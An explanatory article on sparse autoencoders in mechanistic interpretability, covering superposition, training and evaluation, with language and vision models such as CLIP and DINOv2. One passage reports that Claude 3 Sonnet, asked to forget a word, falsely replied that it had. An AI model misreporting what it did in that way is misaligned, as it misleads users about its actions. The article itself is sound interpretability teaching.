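# Sparse Autoencoders for Finding Features in Neural Networks, Including Vision Models

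## Neurons, features and superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a larger one. It rewrites each list of numbers inside the larger network as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a learned set of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as a dog's ear or a passage of legal text. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It became prominent in 2023 through work on language models, and researchers have since applied it to networks that classify, describe and generate images. They still disagree about whether it finds the units a network really uses.

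The method grew out of trouble with a simpler plan, which was to read a network's own neurons one at a time.

### Activations, neurons and tokens

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input position, such as a word or a region of an image. An activation of 768 numbers is also a vector in a 768-dimensional space, so it has a length, a direction and an angle to other vectors.

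A neuron is a single entry in that list. Strictly, the word applies only to layers where the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, because this gives the individual entries a special status. Entries have no such status in the running vector that a transformer, the design behind most language models, passes from layer to layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a linear transformation to such a space and undo it in the next set of weights. The network would behave exactly as before, even though the numbers in every entry would be different.

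*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch's colour values into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and the sum is called a patch token. The sequence also includes a CLS token (short for "classification"), a vector that doesn't belong to any patch. In each of the 12 layers, every token takes in information from all the others and then passes through a small two-layer network, the MLP. A patch token from a late layer therefore carries information about more than its own patch. After the last layer,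 the CLS token serves as a summary of the whole image, and the classifier uses only that token.

### CLIP and DINOv2

The research on vision repeatedly uses two image encoders, which are networks that turn images into activations for other programs to use. The two were trained on different tasks.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item. Training takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other 32,767 captions. Because the trained encoders share a space, CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of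 written class names. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50. Some versions of CLIP use older convolutional designs and three use vision transformers. In names such as ViT-L/14, "L" gives the size (Large) and "14" gives the width of a patch in pixels.

Meta's DINOv2 learned without any text. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so an encoder trained on them may lose pixel-level detail. They collected 142 million images and trained a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. One part of the objective compares the two networks' CLS tokens when they receive different crops of the same image. The other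 trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches that are hidden from the student.

This second part trains the patch tokens directly. CLIP's training matches only the CLS token of its vision transformers with captions, so the patch tokens are trained only through their effect on the CLS token. Both models produce many activations. A commonly used Base-sized DINOv2 produces 261 for one image at every layer: 256 patch tokens, the CLS token and four extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch.

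### Why single neurons disappointed

Early results with neurons were encouraging. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. They found some neurons that respond to curves of one orientation and others that respond to dogs' heads at any angle. They also used the weights to trace how the network assembles a curve from shorter curves and lines.

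Olah and colleagues also described a neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was detecting some subtle shape common to all three, they generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

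Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later measured this problem in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). They showed 481 people nine images that strongly excite a unit of a network, along with nine contrasting images, and asked which of two new images belonged with the first set. The units were neurons of two image classifiers for some participants and directions that combine many neurons for others. The directions were found with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method related to the sparse autoencoder. People chose correctly more often for the directions, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The task measures only whether the images share a visible pattern, which is the minimum one would require before naming a unit.

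A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and a polysemantic neuron fails to isolate one. Features are hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues note that counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network learned before any chemist discovered it. They tentatively define features as properties that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a large enough network.

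### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why training would produce a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. It holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations, one for each feature. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Any single neuron's activation can therefore include contributions from many features.

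Three features and two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let each feature have a vector of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Both neurons are polysemantic. The first rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, while the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. The next layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector (multiplying entry by entry, then adding) and applying a ReLU. Here, each feature vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

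| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Activation | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the reading is exact because the overlap with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two active features interfere, so at equal strength each reads as half its true value, and if one is much weaker it reads as zero. All three together cancel out. A slower procedure that searched for the smallest non-negative strengths consistent with the activation would recover both pairs correctly (mathematicians call this kind of recovery compressed sensing), but even this could not distinguish the last row from an input with no features.

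The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. About 5% of the inputs that contain any feature then contain two or more, and the reading goes wrong only on those. If each is active on half of inputs, the share is 57%. Elhage and colleagues argue that real-world features are sparse, since most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, no curve and no dog's head.

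They also showed that training can find such arrangements unaided. Their toy networks squeeze a list of artificial features through a smaller number of dimensions and try to restore it. For a version without the ReLU, the error behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of overlap. For three features of importance 1, storing two at right angles and dropping the third costs 1, while the triangle costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so superposition is a bad bargain. The ReLU changes the sums: as long as one feature is active at a time, the triangle costs nothing. In the experiments, networks with a ReLU and two dimensions for five features kept just the two most important ones when features were frequently active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time they stored four, in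 two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon.

Real layers have many more dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. Eight active features would then shift the reading of a ninth by about 0.1, which a small negative offset before the ReLU can mostly remove. With 200 features active at once, the reading would shift by about 0.5.

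None of this proves that the cat and car neuron came about in this way. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one candidate cause of it. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. The simplest is that features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features stored along the diagonals of a two-neuron plane make both neurons polysemantic, even though there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere with each other. The direct evidence in *Zoom In* was a circuit in InceptionV1 where a clean car neuron in one layer appeared to spread its feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata, who had helped to find the circuit, rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Elhage and colleagues were also cautious about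 their own result, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One reason for caution is that their main experiments, like most later ones, used features that occur independently, whereas fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in photographs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues make this point about the field as a whole in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

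### The linear representation hypothesis

Work on sparse autoencoders usually starts from a more formal statement, the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give, one can write every activation a of a layer, a vector of d numbers, as

a = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

where D₁ to D_c are fixed directions of length 1 and the coefficients z change from one activation to the next. Three conditions apply:

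1. There are many more directions than dimensions (c ≫ d).
2. The directions are nearly orthogonal: the dot product of any two different ones is at most some small number ε in size.
3. Few directions are active at once: at most k of the coefficients differ from zero, with k far smaller than c.

The triangle illustrates the mechanism but does not qualify, because it has only 3 directions in 2 dimensions and an overlap of 0.5 is not small. Fel and colleagues' work on DINOv2 shows the intended scale, with 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions and at most 8 active per token. They chose the number of directions and the limit of 8 for their autoencoder, and the network's own features may not match them.

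The three conditions are purely geometric. A computer could draw 32,000 random directions, add up eight at a time with random strengths, and produce vectors that satisfy all three conditions but represent nothing. Most statements of the hypothesis therefore include a separate claim, that each direction corresponds to something a person can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the three conditions are at most necessary for the full hypothesis, and that researchers who measure only sparsity or orthogonality assume people can understand the directions without testing whether they can.

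Both parts remain conjectures about trained networks. Fel and colleagues adopt the geometric part as a working baseline and report that DINOv2 departs from it in several respects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, which weakens the case for abandoning neurons as units of analysis in those models. But if the hypothesis holds for a layer, even approximately, finding features becomes a well-defined mathematical problem of recovering the directions D, and the few nonzero coefficients for each activation, from a large sample of activations.

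## How a sparse autoencoder works

The problem of recovering directions and coefficients from a large sample predates the networks described above. In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns such that a weighted sum of just a few could approximate any small patch of a photograph of a natural scene, an approach called sparse coding. They obtained short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the stimuli that excite cells in the first stage of the visual cortex. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces dictionary learning back to this work. It also notes that Olshausen and Field used the coefficients to model biological neurons, whereas the newer research treats the neurons as the data and the coefficients as the unknowns.

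Dictionary-learning algorithms usually alternate between searching for a few coefficients that reproduce each input, with the directions held fixed, and improving the directions. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, is a classic example. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single formula that computes all the coefficients for an input, and training adjusts the formula and the directions together. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey trained autoencoders of this kind on images in 2013, keeping only the k largest coefficients for each input. In 2023, following an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of language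 models.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation a, a list of d numbers, into c numbers z₁ to z_c, one for each latent. The decoder turns these back into an approximation of the activation, written â. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

z = ReLU(W(a − b) + e)

â = b + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

- W is a table of encoder weights with c rows and d columns. Each latent has one row, and its value depends on the dot product of that row with the centred activation.
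- b is a list of d learned numbers, which usually starts near the average activation. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back.
- e holds one learned number per latent. A negative number acts as a threshold that the dot product must exceed before the latent becomes active.
- D₁ to D_c are the decoder directions, which together form the dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents on activations of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 32. Each autoencoder has about 38 million adjustable numbers, nearly all of them in W and the dictionary.

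Training minimises the average of a loss over many activations:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of a and â. The second is the L1 penalty. An L1 penalty adds up absolute values, but the ReLU leaves no negative values here, so a plain sum is enough. The researcher chooses λ, a positive number that sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity relative to error.

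Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reach zero error with a dictionary that only lists the neurons and reveals nothing new. It could assign two latents to each neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values, and copy the activation exactly. For 768 neurons, this takes 1,536 latents, with about 768 active at a time.

Training relies on gradients, so the penalty must change as a latent's value changes. The L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' values, falls steadily as a value falls. Counting the active latents would penalize them more directly, but the count has no useful gradient because it stays the same when a latent drops from 2 to 1.9. The L1 penalty also makes the values of active latents slightly too small, a bias called shrinkage. Suppose one latent is active and its direction fits the activation perfectly at a value of 2. The loss at value z is (2 − z)² + λz,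 which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2 rather than at 2.

The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without making its latents any sparser. If it halved every latent's value and doubled the length of every decoder direction, the penalty would drop by half and the reconstruction would stay the same. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Templeton et al. let the lengths vary but multiplied each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its direction, which has the same effect.

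Two numbers summarise how well a trained autoencoder meets these competing aims. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the variation in the data:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

where ā is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the mean scores 0. Some researchers compute the ratio separately for each entry of the activation and then average, which gives entries with little variation as much weight as the others. The three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

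A low L0 and accurate reconstruction don't guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would capture no structure in the activations.

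### Three directions by hand

The triangle from the previous section can be treated as a small autoencoder with two-dimensional activations and three latents. Its decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Cunningham and colleagues mostly used "tied" weights, where each latent's row in the encoder equals its decoder direction. With tied weights and zero biases, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and then applies the ReLU, as before.

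For example, the activation (2, 0) contains only the first feature, at strength 2. The dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), an exact reconstruction.

When the activation is the sum of the first two directions, (0.5, 0.87), the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same half-strength values as in the previous section. The decoder returns 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.25, 0.43), which is half the activation. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. The correct values, 1, 1 and 0, would give a lower loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

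Better encoder weights or more training cannot fully fix this, because the limit comes from the encoder's one-step formula. The first latent should equal 1 whenever the first feature has strength 1, whether that feature appears alone, as in the activation (1, 0), or with one of the others, as in (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). These three points don't lie on one line, so a weighted sum plus a bias that equals 1 at all three must equal 1 everywhere, including on activations that contain only the second feature.

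Separate encoder weights can still reduce interference between similar latents in a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 strings (data written as text) whose decoder directions were close together. The latents' encoder weights pointed further apart, which helped keep each latent from firing on the others' strings. In a replication, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between each latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction, whereas tied weights would give 1.

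### Training

The network under study stays frozen throughout: training changes only the autoencoder. It also requires no labels. The procedure has four main steps.

**Collecting activations.** Researchers run the network over a large dataset and save the activations of one layer. Stevens and colleagues ran vision transformers on ImageNet and saved activations from the eleventh of twelve layers. Each image has 196 patch tokens, so the 1.28 million training images yield about 250 million activations, which take up more than 700 gigabytes. The group trained each autoencoder on 100 million activations. For a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them so that each training batch mixed many texts. They used 8 billion activations and reported that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper".

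**Centring and scaling.** Stevens's group subtracted the mean activation and scaled every activation to length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied all activations by one common number, which preserves their relative lengths. The same λ has a weaker effect when activations are larger, because doubling every activation multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty by only two. This is one reason the λ of 5 that Templeton's group used cannot be compared with the values near 0.001 in the vision work.

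Training processes activations in batches, each containing 16,384 in the vision work. For each batch, the computer calculates the loss and how it changes with each weight and bias, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss. At that batch size, 100 million activations provide about 6,100 updates. Stevens's group gradually raised λ and the step size from zero over the first 500 updates.

**Restoring unit length.** Each update can change the length of the decoder directions, so the program rescales them to length 1 afterwards. Bricken and colleagues got slightly better results when they also removed the part of each gradient that points along its decoder direction before the update. That part would only change the direction's length, which the rescaling would undo.

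Nothing in this procedure determines the right λ, so an autoencoder's L0 depends partly on its makers' choice. When Cunningham's group varied λ, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural value. Bricken's group looked for a single measure of an autoencoder's success and found none that satisfied them. Stevens and colleagues tried three values of λ and chose one by inspecting the resulting latents.

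### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never start again. They don't recover because the ReLU outputs zero whenever a latent's weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every activation, a small change to the latent's encoder weights doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't adjust them. The latent's decoder direction doesn't change either, because it is multiplied by zero and adds nothing to the reconstruction.

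Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by "resampling". At four points in training, they listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 updates, or about 100 million activations. They measured the loss on 819,200 activations and drew one for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the activation's loss, so that badly reconstructed activations were most likely to be chosen. They scaled the chosen activation to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They set the latent's encoder weights to the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, which kept the revived latent from firing strongly at first. Resampling produced more interpretable latents, although the loss jumped after each round.

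Counting only dead latents can also understate how many latents are wasted. Bricken's group found a cluster of latents that fired about once in ten million tokens, and almost none of these had a recognisable meaning. Nanda found no dead latents in his replication, but more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder weights.

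Larger dictionaries tend to have a higher share of dead latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left roughly 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no countermeasures. To reduce this, they started each latent with encoder weights that matched its decoder direction and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones. The extra term gives dead latents a gradient again. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, 7% were dead.

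### One pass or a search

The toy encoder returned only half of (0.5, 0.87). A search can do better with the same three directions. Matching pursuit, a standard method from 1993, picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that much of it, and repeats the process on what is left:

| Step | Direction used | Values so far | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
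| 2 | second | 0.50, 0.75, 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | first | 0.88, 0.75, 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | second | 0.88, 0.94, 0 | 0.01 |

The values approach the correct 1, 1, 0. The one-pass encoder stops at a squared error of 0.25.

Searches have limits too. Finding the best small set of directions for an activation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so practical methods take shortcuts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, cite a theorem on when two such shortcuts are certain to succeed. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, they recover every combination of k directions as long as

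k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For the triangle, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the theorem guarantees success only when one feature is active. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.036, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active directions, even if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. The condition is stricter than necessary in most cases, as the search in the table illustrates.

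Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before choosing the autoencoder, for two reasons. First, it is faster. The encoder needs only one matrix multiplication per activation, while searches taking one millisecond each, run one after another, would take about three months for their 8 billion activations. Second, a search might be "too strong", because it could recover information that is present in an activation but that the network itself cannot extract, since the network's layers, like the encoder, consist of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. By this argument, the encoder's weakness keeps the results closer to what the network can use. This is plausible for a single layer, but less clear for a network with many layers left to run, which can perform several steps of computation on the same activation.

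Valentin and colleagues developed a much faster version of K-SVD, called DB-KSVD. It finds coefficients by matching pursuit. Then, for each direction in turn, it collects the activations that use that direction, subtracts the contributions of all other directions, and replaces the direction with the one that best fits the remainder. By working in batches and spreading the updates over 128 processor threads, they learned 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B in about eight minutes. They estimate that ordinary K-SVD would have taken over 30 days.

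Valentin's group compared DB-KSVD with existing autoencoders on that model, using six measures from the SAEBench benchmark. DB-KSVD beat the basic ReLU autoencoder on nearly every measure except the score for how well an AI-written description predicts a direction's activity. Newer autoencoders, which still encode in one pass, scored about the same as DB-KSVD on the other measures and higher on that one. DB-KSVD also learned many near-duplicate directions, which the group suspects made its directions harder to describe.

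They repeated the comparison on the CLS tokens of two sizes of DINOv2, again with 4,096 directions. These are the results with 32 directions active per image:

| Model and method | Explained variance | Classification from one direction | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small, autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 Small, DB-KSVD | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 Base, autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
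| DINOv2 Base, DB-KSVD | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The third column gives the accuracy of telling one ImageNet class from all the others using only the most relevant direction. The last column gives the correlation between a direction's activity on an image and CLIP's score for how well a written description of the direction fits that image. DB-KSVD reconstructed the activations better, but the autoencoder's directions were better at isolating single classes.

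The DINOv2 comparison tests only the dictionaries, because Valentin's group used matching pursuit to encode the activations for both methods. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% of the autoencoder's, so one direction could represent two opposite things. This may account for part of DB-KSVD's lead in reconstruction. The language results are the better test of one-pass encoding, because the autoencoders used their own encoders there, and the newer ones lost little by doing so. Valentin's group suggests that two such different methods score similarly because both are close to the best possible result. But both also assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so they would share any error that follows from that assumption.

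### Reading and editing a latent

A trained latent consists of a row of encoder weights and a decoder direction, and it has no label. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a large dataset through the network and the autoencoder and look at the inputs on which the latent has its highest values. They usually highlight the tokens where it is active in text, or the patches in images. Stevens and colleagues also start from part of an image and look for the latents that respond to it. A user marks some patches, such as those covering the wing of a blue jay. The program encodes each patch, adds up each latent's values over the marked patches, selects the latents with the largest totals and displays the dataset images that activate them most. For the wing, one latent appeared to respond to blue feathers.

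The top examples show only the upper end of a latent's range. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent in a small language model that fires most strongly on apostrophes and more weakly on other punctuation. To cover the rest of the range, Templeton and colleagues also sample examples at regular steps between zero and the maximum. They add that a latent could respond consistently to something without affecting what the network does, and examples alone would not reveal this. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the latent's value and watch the output.

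Simply passing an edited reconstruction to the next layer would confuse two effects, because the reconstruction is imperfect even before the edit. When Cunningham's group replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with unedited reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The usual recipe avoids this by adding the error back. Stevens and colleagues set it out in six steps:

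1. Encode the activation a to get the latents' values, and decode them to get â.
2. Compute the reconstruction error a − â and store it.
3. Change the value of one latent, for example to zero.
4. Decode the changed values.
5. Add the stored error to the result.
6. Run the rest of the network on this new activation and compare its output with the original output.

If step 3 changes nothing, step 5 restores a exactly. If it changes latent i from zᵢ to zᵢ′, everything else cancels and the new activation is

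a′ = a + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)Dᵢ

The edit therefore moves the activation along one decoder direction. The encoder's only role is to supply the current value zᵢ, which determines how far to move. Setting the latent to zero removes its contribution. Templeton's group also "clamped" latents to several times the highest value observed, and Cunningham's group copied in values from a different sentence.

Adding the error back also preserves whatever the encoder missed. In the toy example, the activation (0.5, 0.87) contains the first two features at strength 1, but the encoder gives each latent the value 0.5. Setting the second latent to zero subtracts 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves (0.75, 0.43). Removing the second feature completely would have left (1, 0). The error term still carries half of that feature, but encoding the edited activation again gives 0.75, 0 and 0, as if the second feature were gone.

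## Why the method scaled to large models

By 2023, researchers already had several ways to find meaningful directions in a trained network's activations. Most of these methods, like the sparse autoencoder, do not change the network's weights. They differ in how much the researcher must know in advance and in how many directions they can find.

### Other ways to find directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Neither needs labels, but in their standard forms both return at most one direction per dimension of the activation. They therefore couldn't give each of the three features in the earlier two-dimensional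 triangle its own direction.

A supervised probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is in French, from activations. A concept vector is simpler and is often the average activation on examples of a concept minus the average on examples without it. Both methods can find a direction that PCA would miss, but only for a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of.

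| Method | Labelled examples needed | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | none | at most the dimension of the activation |
| ICA | none | at most the dimension of the activation |
| Supervised probe | a set for each concept | one per concept |
| Concept vector | a set for each concept | one per concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | as many as the researcher chooses |

Researchers can use a direction from any of these methods to read an activation, or to edit it by adding the direction. The autoencoder's advantage is that one training run supplies thousands or millions of directions to try. Templeton and colleagues report that they could usually find the relevant latents for a new question with one or a few well-chosen prompts.

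Choosing the concepts in advance can also mislead researchers. Templeton and colleagues give the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions for "black piece here" and "white piece here", and concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that it did, with directions for "current player's piece" and "other player's piece".

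In one experiment, the Templeton group found an active latent that few people would have thought to build a probe for in that setting. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. Just before the reply, a latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they clamped this latent to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

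Templeton's group also compared particular latents directly with concept vectors, which they built by subtraction from the same few prompts that had led them to those latents. They could not interpret any of the vectors from the text that activated them most, and most of the vectors failed to steer the model even where the latent had succeeded. But the test favoured the autoencoder, because concept vectors are usually built from far more examples.

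A more radical alternative was to train networks without superposition, in the hope that each neuron would have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic spent a long time on this before giving up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, neurons still had several meanings.

They explain why with a small example in which four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct word.

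- If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the network is certain in a quarter of cases and must guess among three words in the rest. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If it turns on for the first two features, the network always has to guess between two words. The average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training tends to produce neurons with two meanings, which conflicts with the aim of giving each neuron one meaning. Applying a sparse autoencoder to a finished network avoids this conflict and lets researchers study the models that people actually use.

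### What an autoencoder costs

Training a single autoencoder takes much less compute than training a large language model, but much more than training a probe. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of over 2,000 autoencoders trained at Google DeepMind. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations takes about a day, not counting the time needed to run the language model and save its activations. The whole project used more than 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, or roughly 0.01% per autoencoder on average.

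The method is practical for large models because researchers settle for a partial dictionary of features. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that their largest dictionary is orders of magnitude short of all the features in the one layer they studied. They expect that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

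### Two experiments in 2023

A dictionary of thousands of latents is too large to label by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to automate the labeling in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their procedure gives a language model passages that activate a neuron and prompts it to write a short description of what they have in common. The language model then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Bills's group found that GPT-4's descriptions came close to the average quality of human ones, though the language models sometimes missed patterns that depended on the previous or next word.

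The procedure works equally well for latents, and Cunningham and colleagues used it to compare their autoencoders with older methods. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. For each layer, they scored 150 latents, and 150 directions each from PCA, ICA, the raw entries of the vector and a random sample.

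The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer the autoencoder barely improved on the other methods. Cunningham's group suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that later latents may be easier to describe by their effect on the output. The procedure did not include those effects in what it gave the explaining model.

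Scores for individual latents were modest even where the method did well. These are the first five in one early-layer dictionary, in the arbitrary order in which the autoencoder stores them:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
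| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A second test measured how the directions affect a model's predictions. If a sentence says that Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, a language model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. Cunningham's group ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved the latents' values, and copied a growing number of them into the run on the original sentence. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. Getting equally close with PCA components took more components and larger changes to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA, which suggests that sparsity was the cause.

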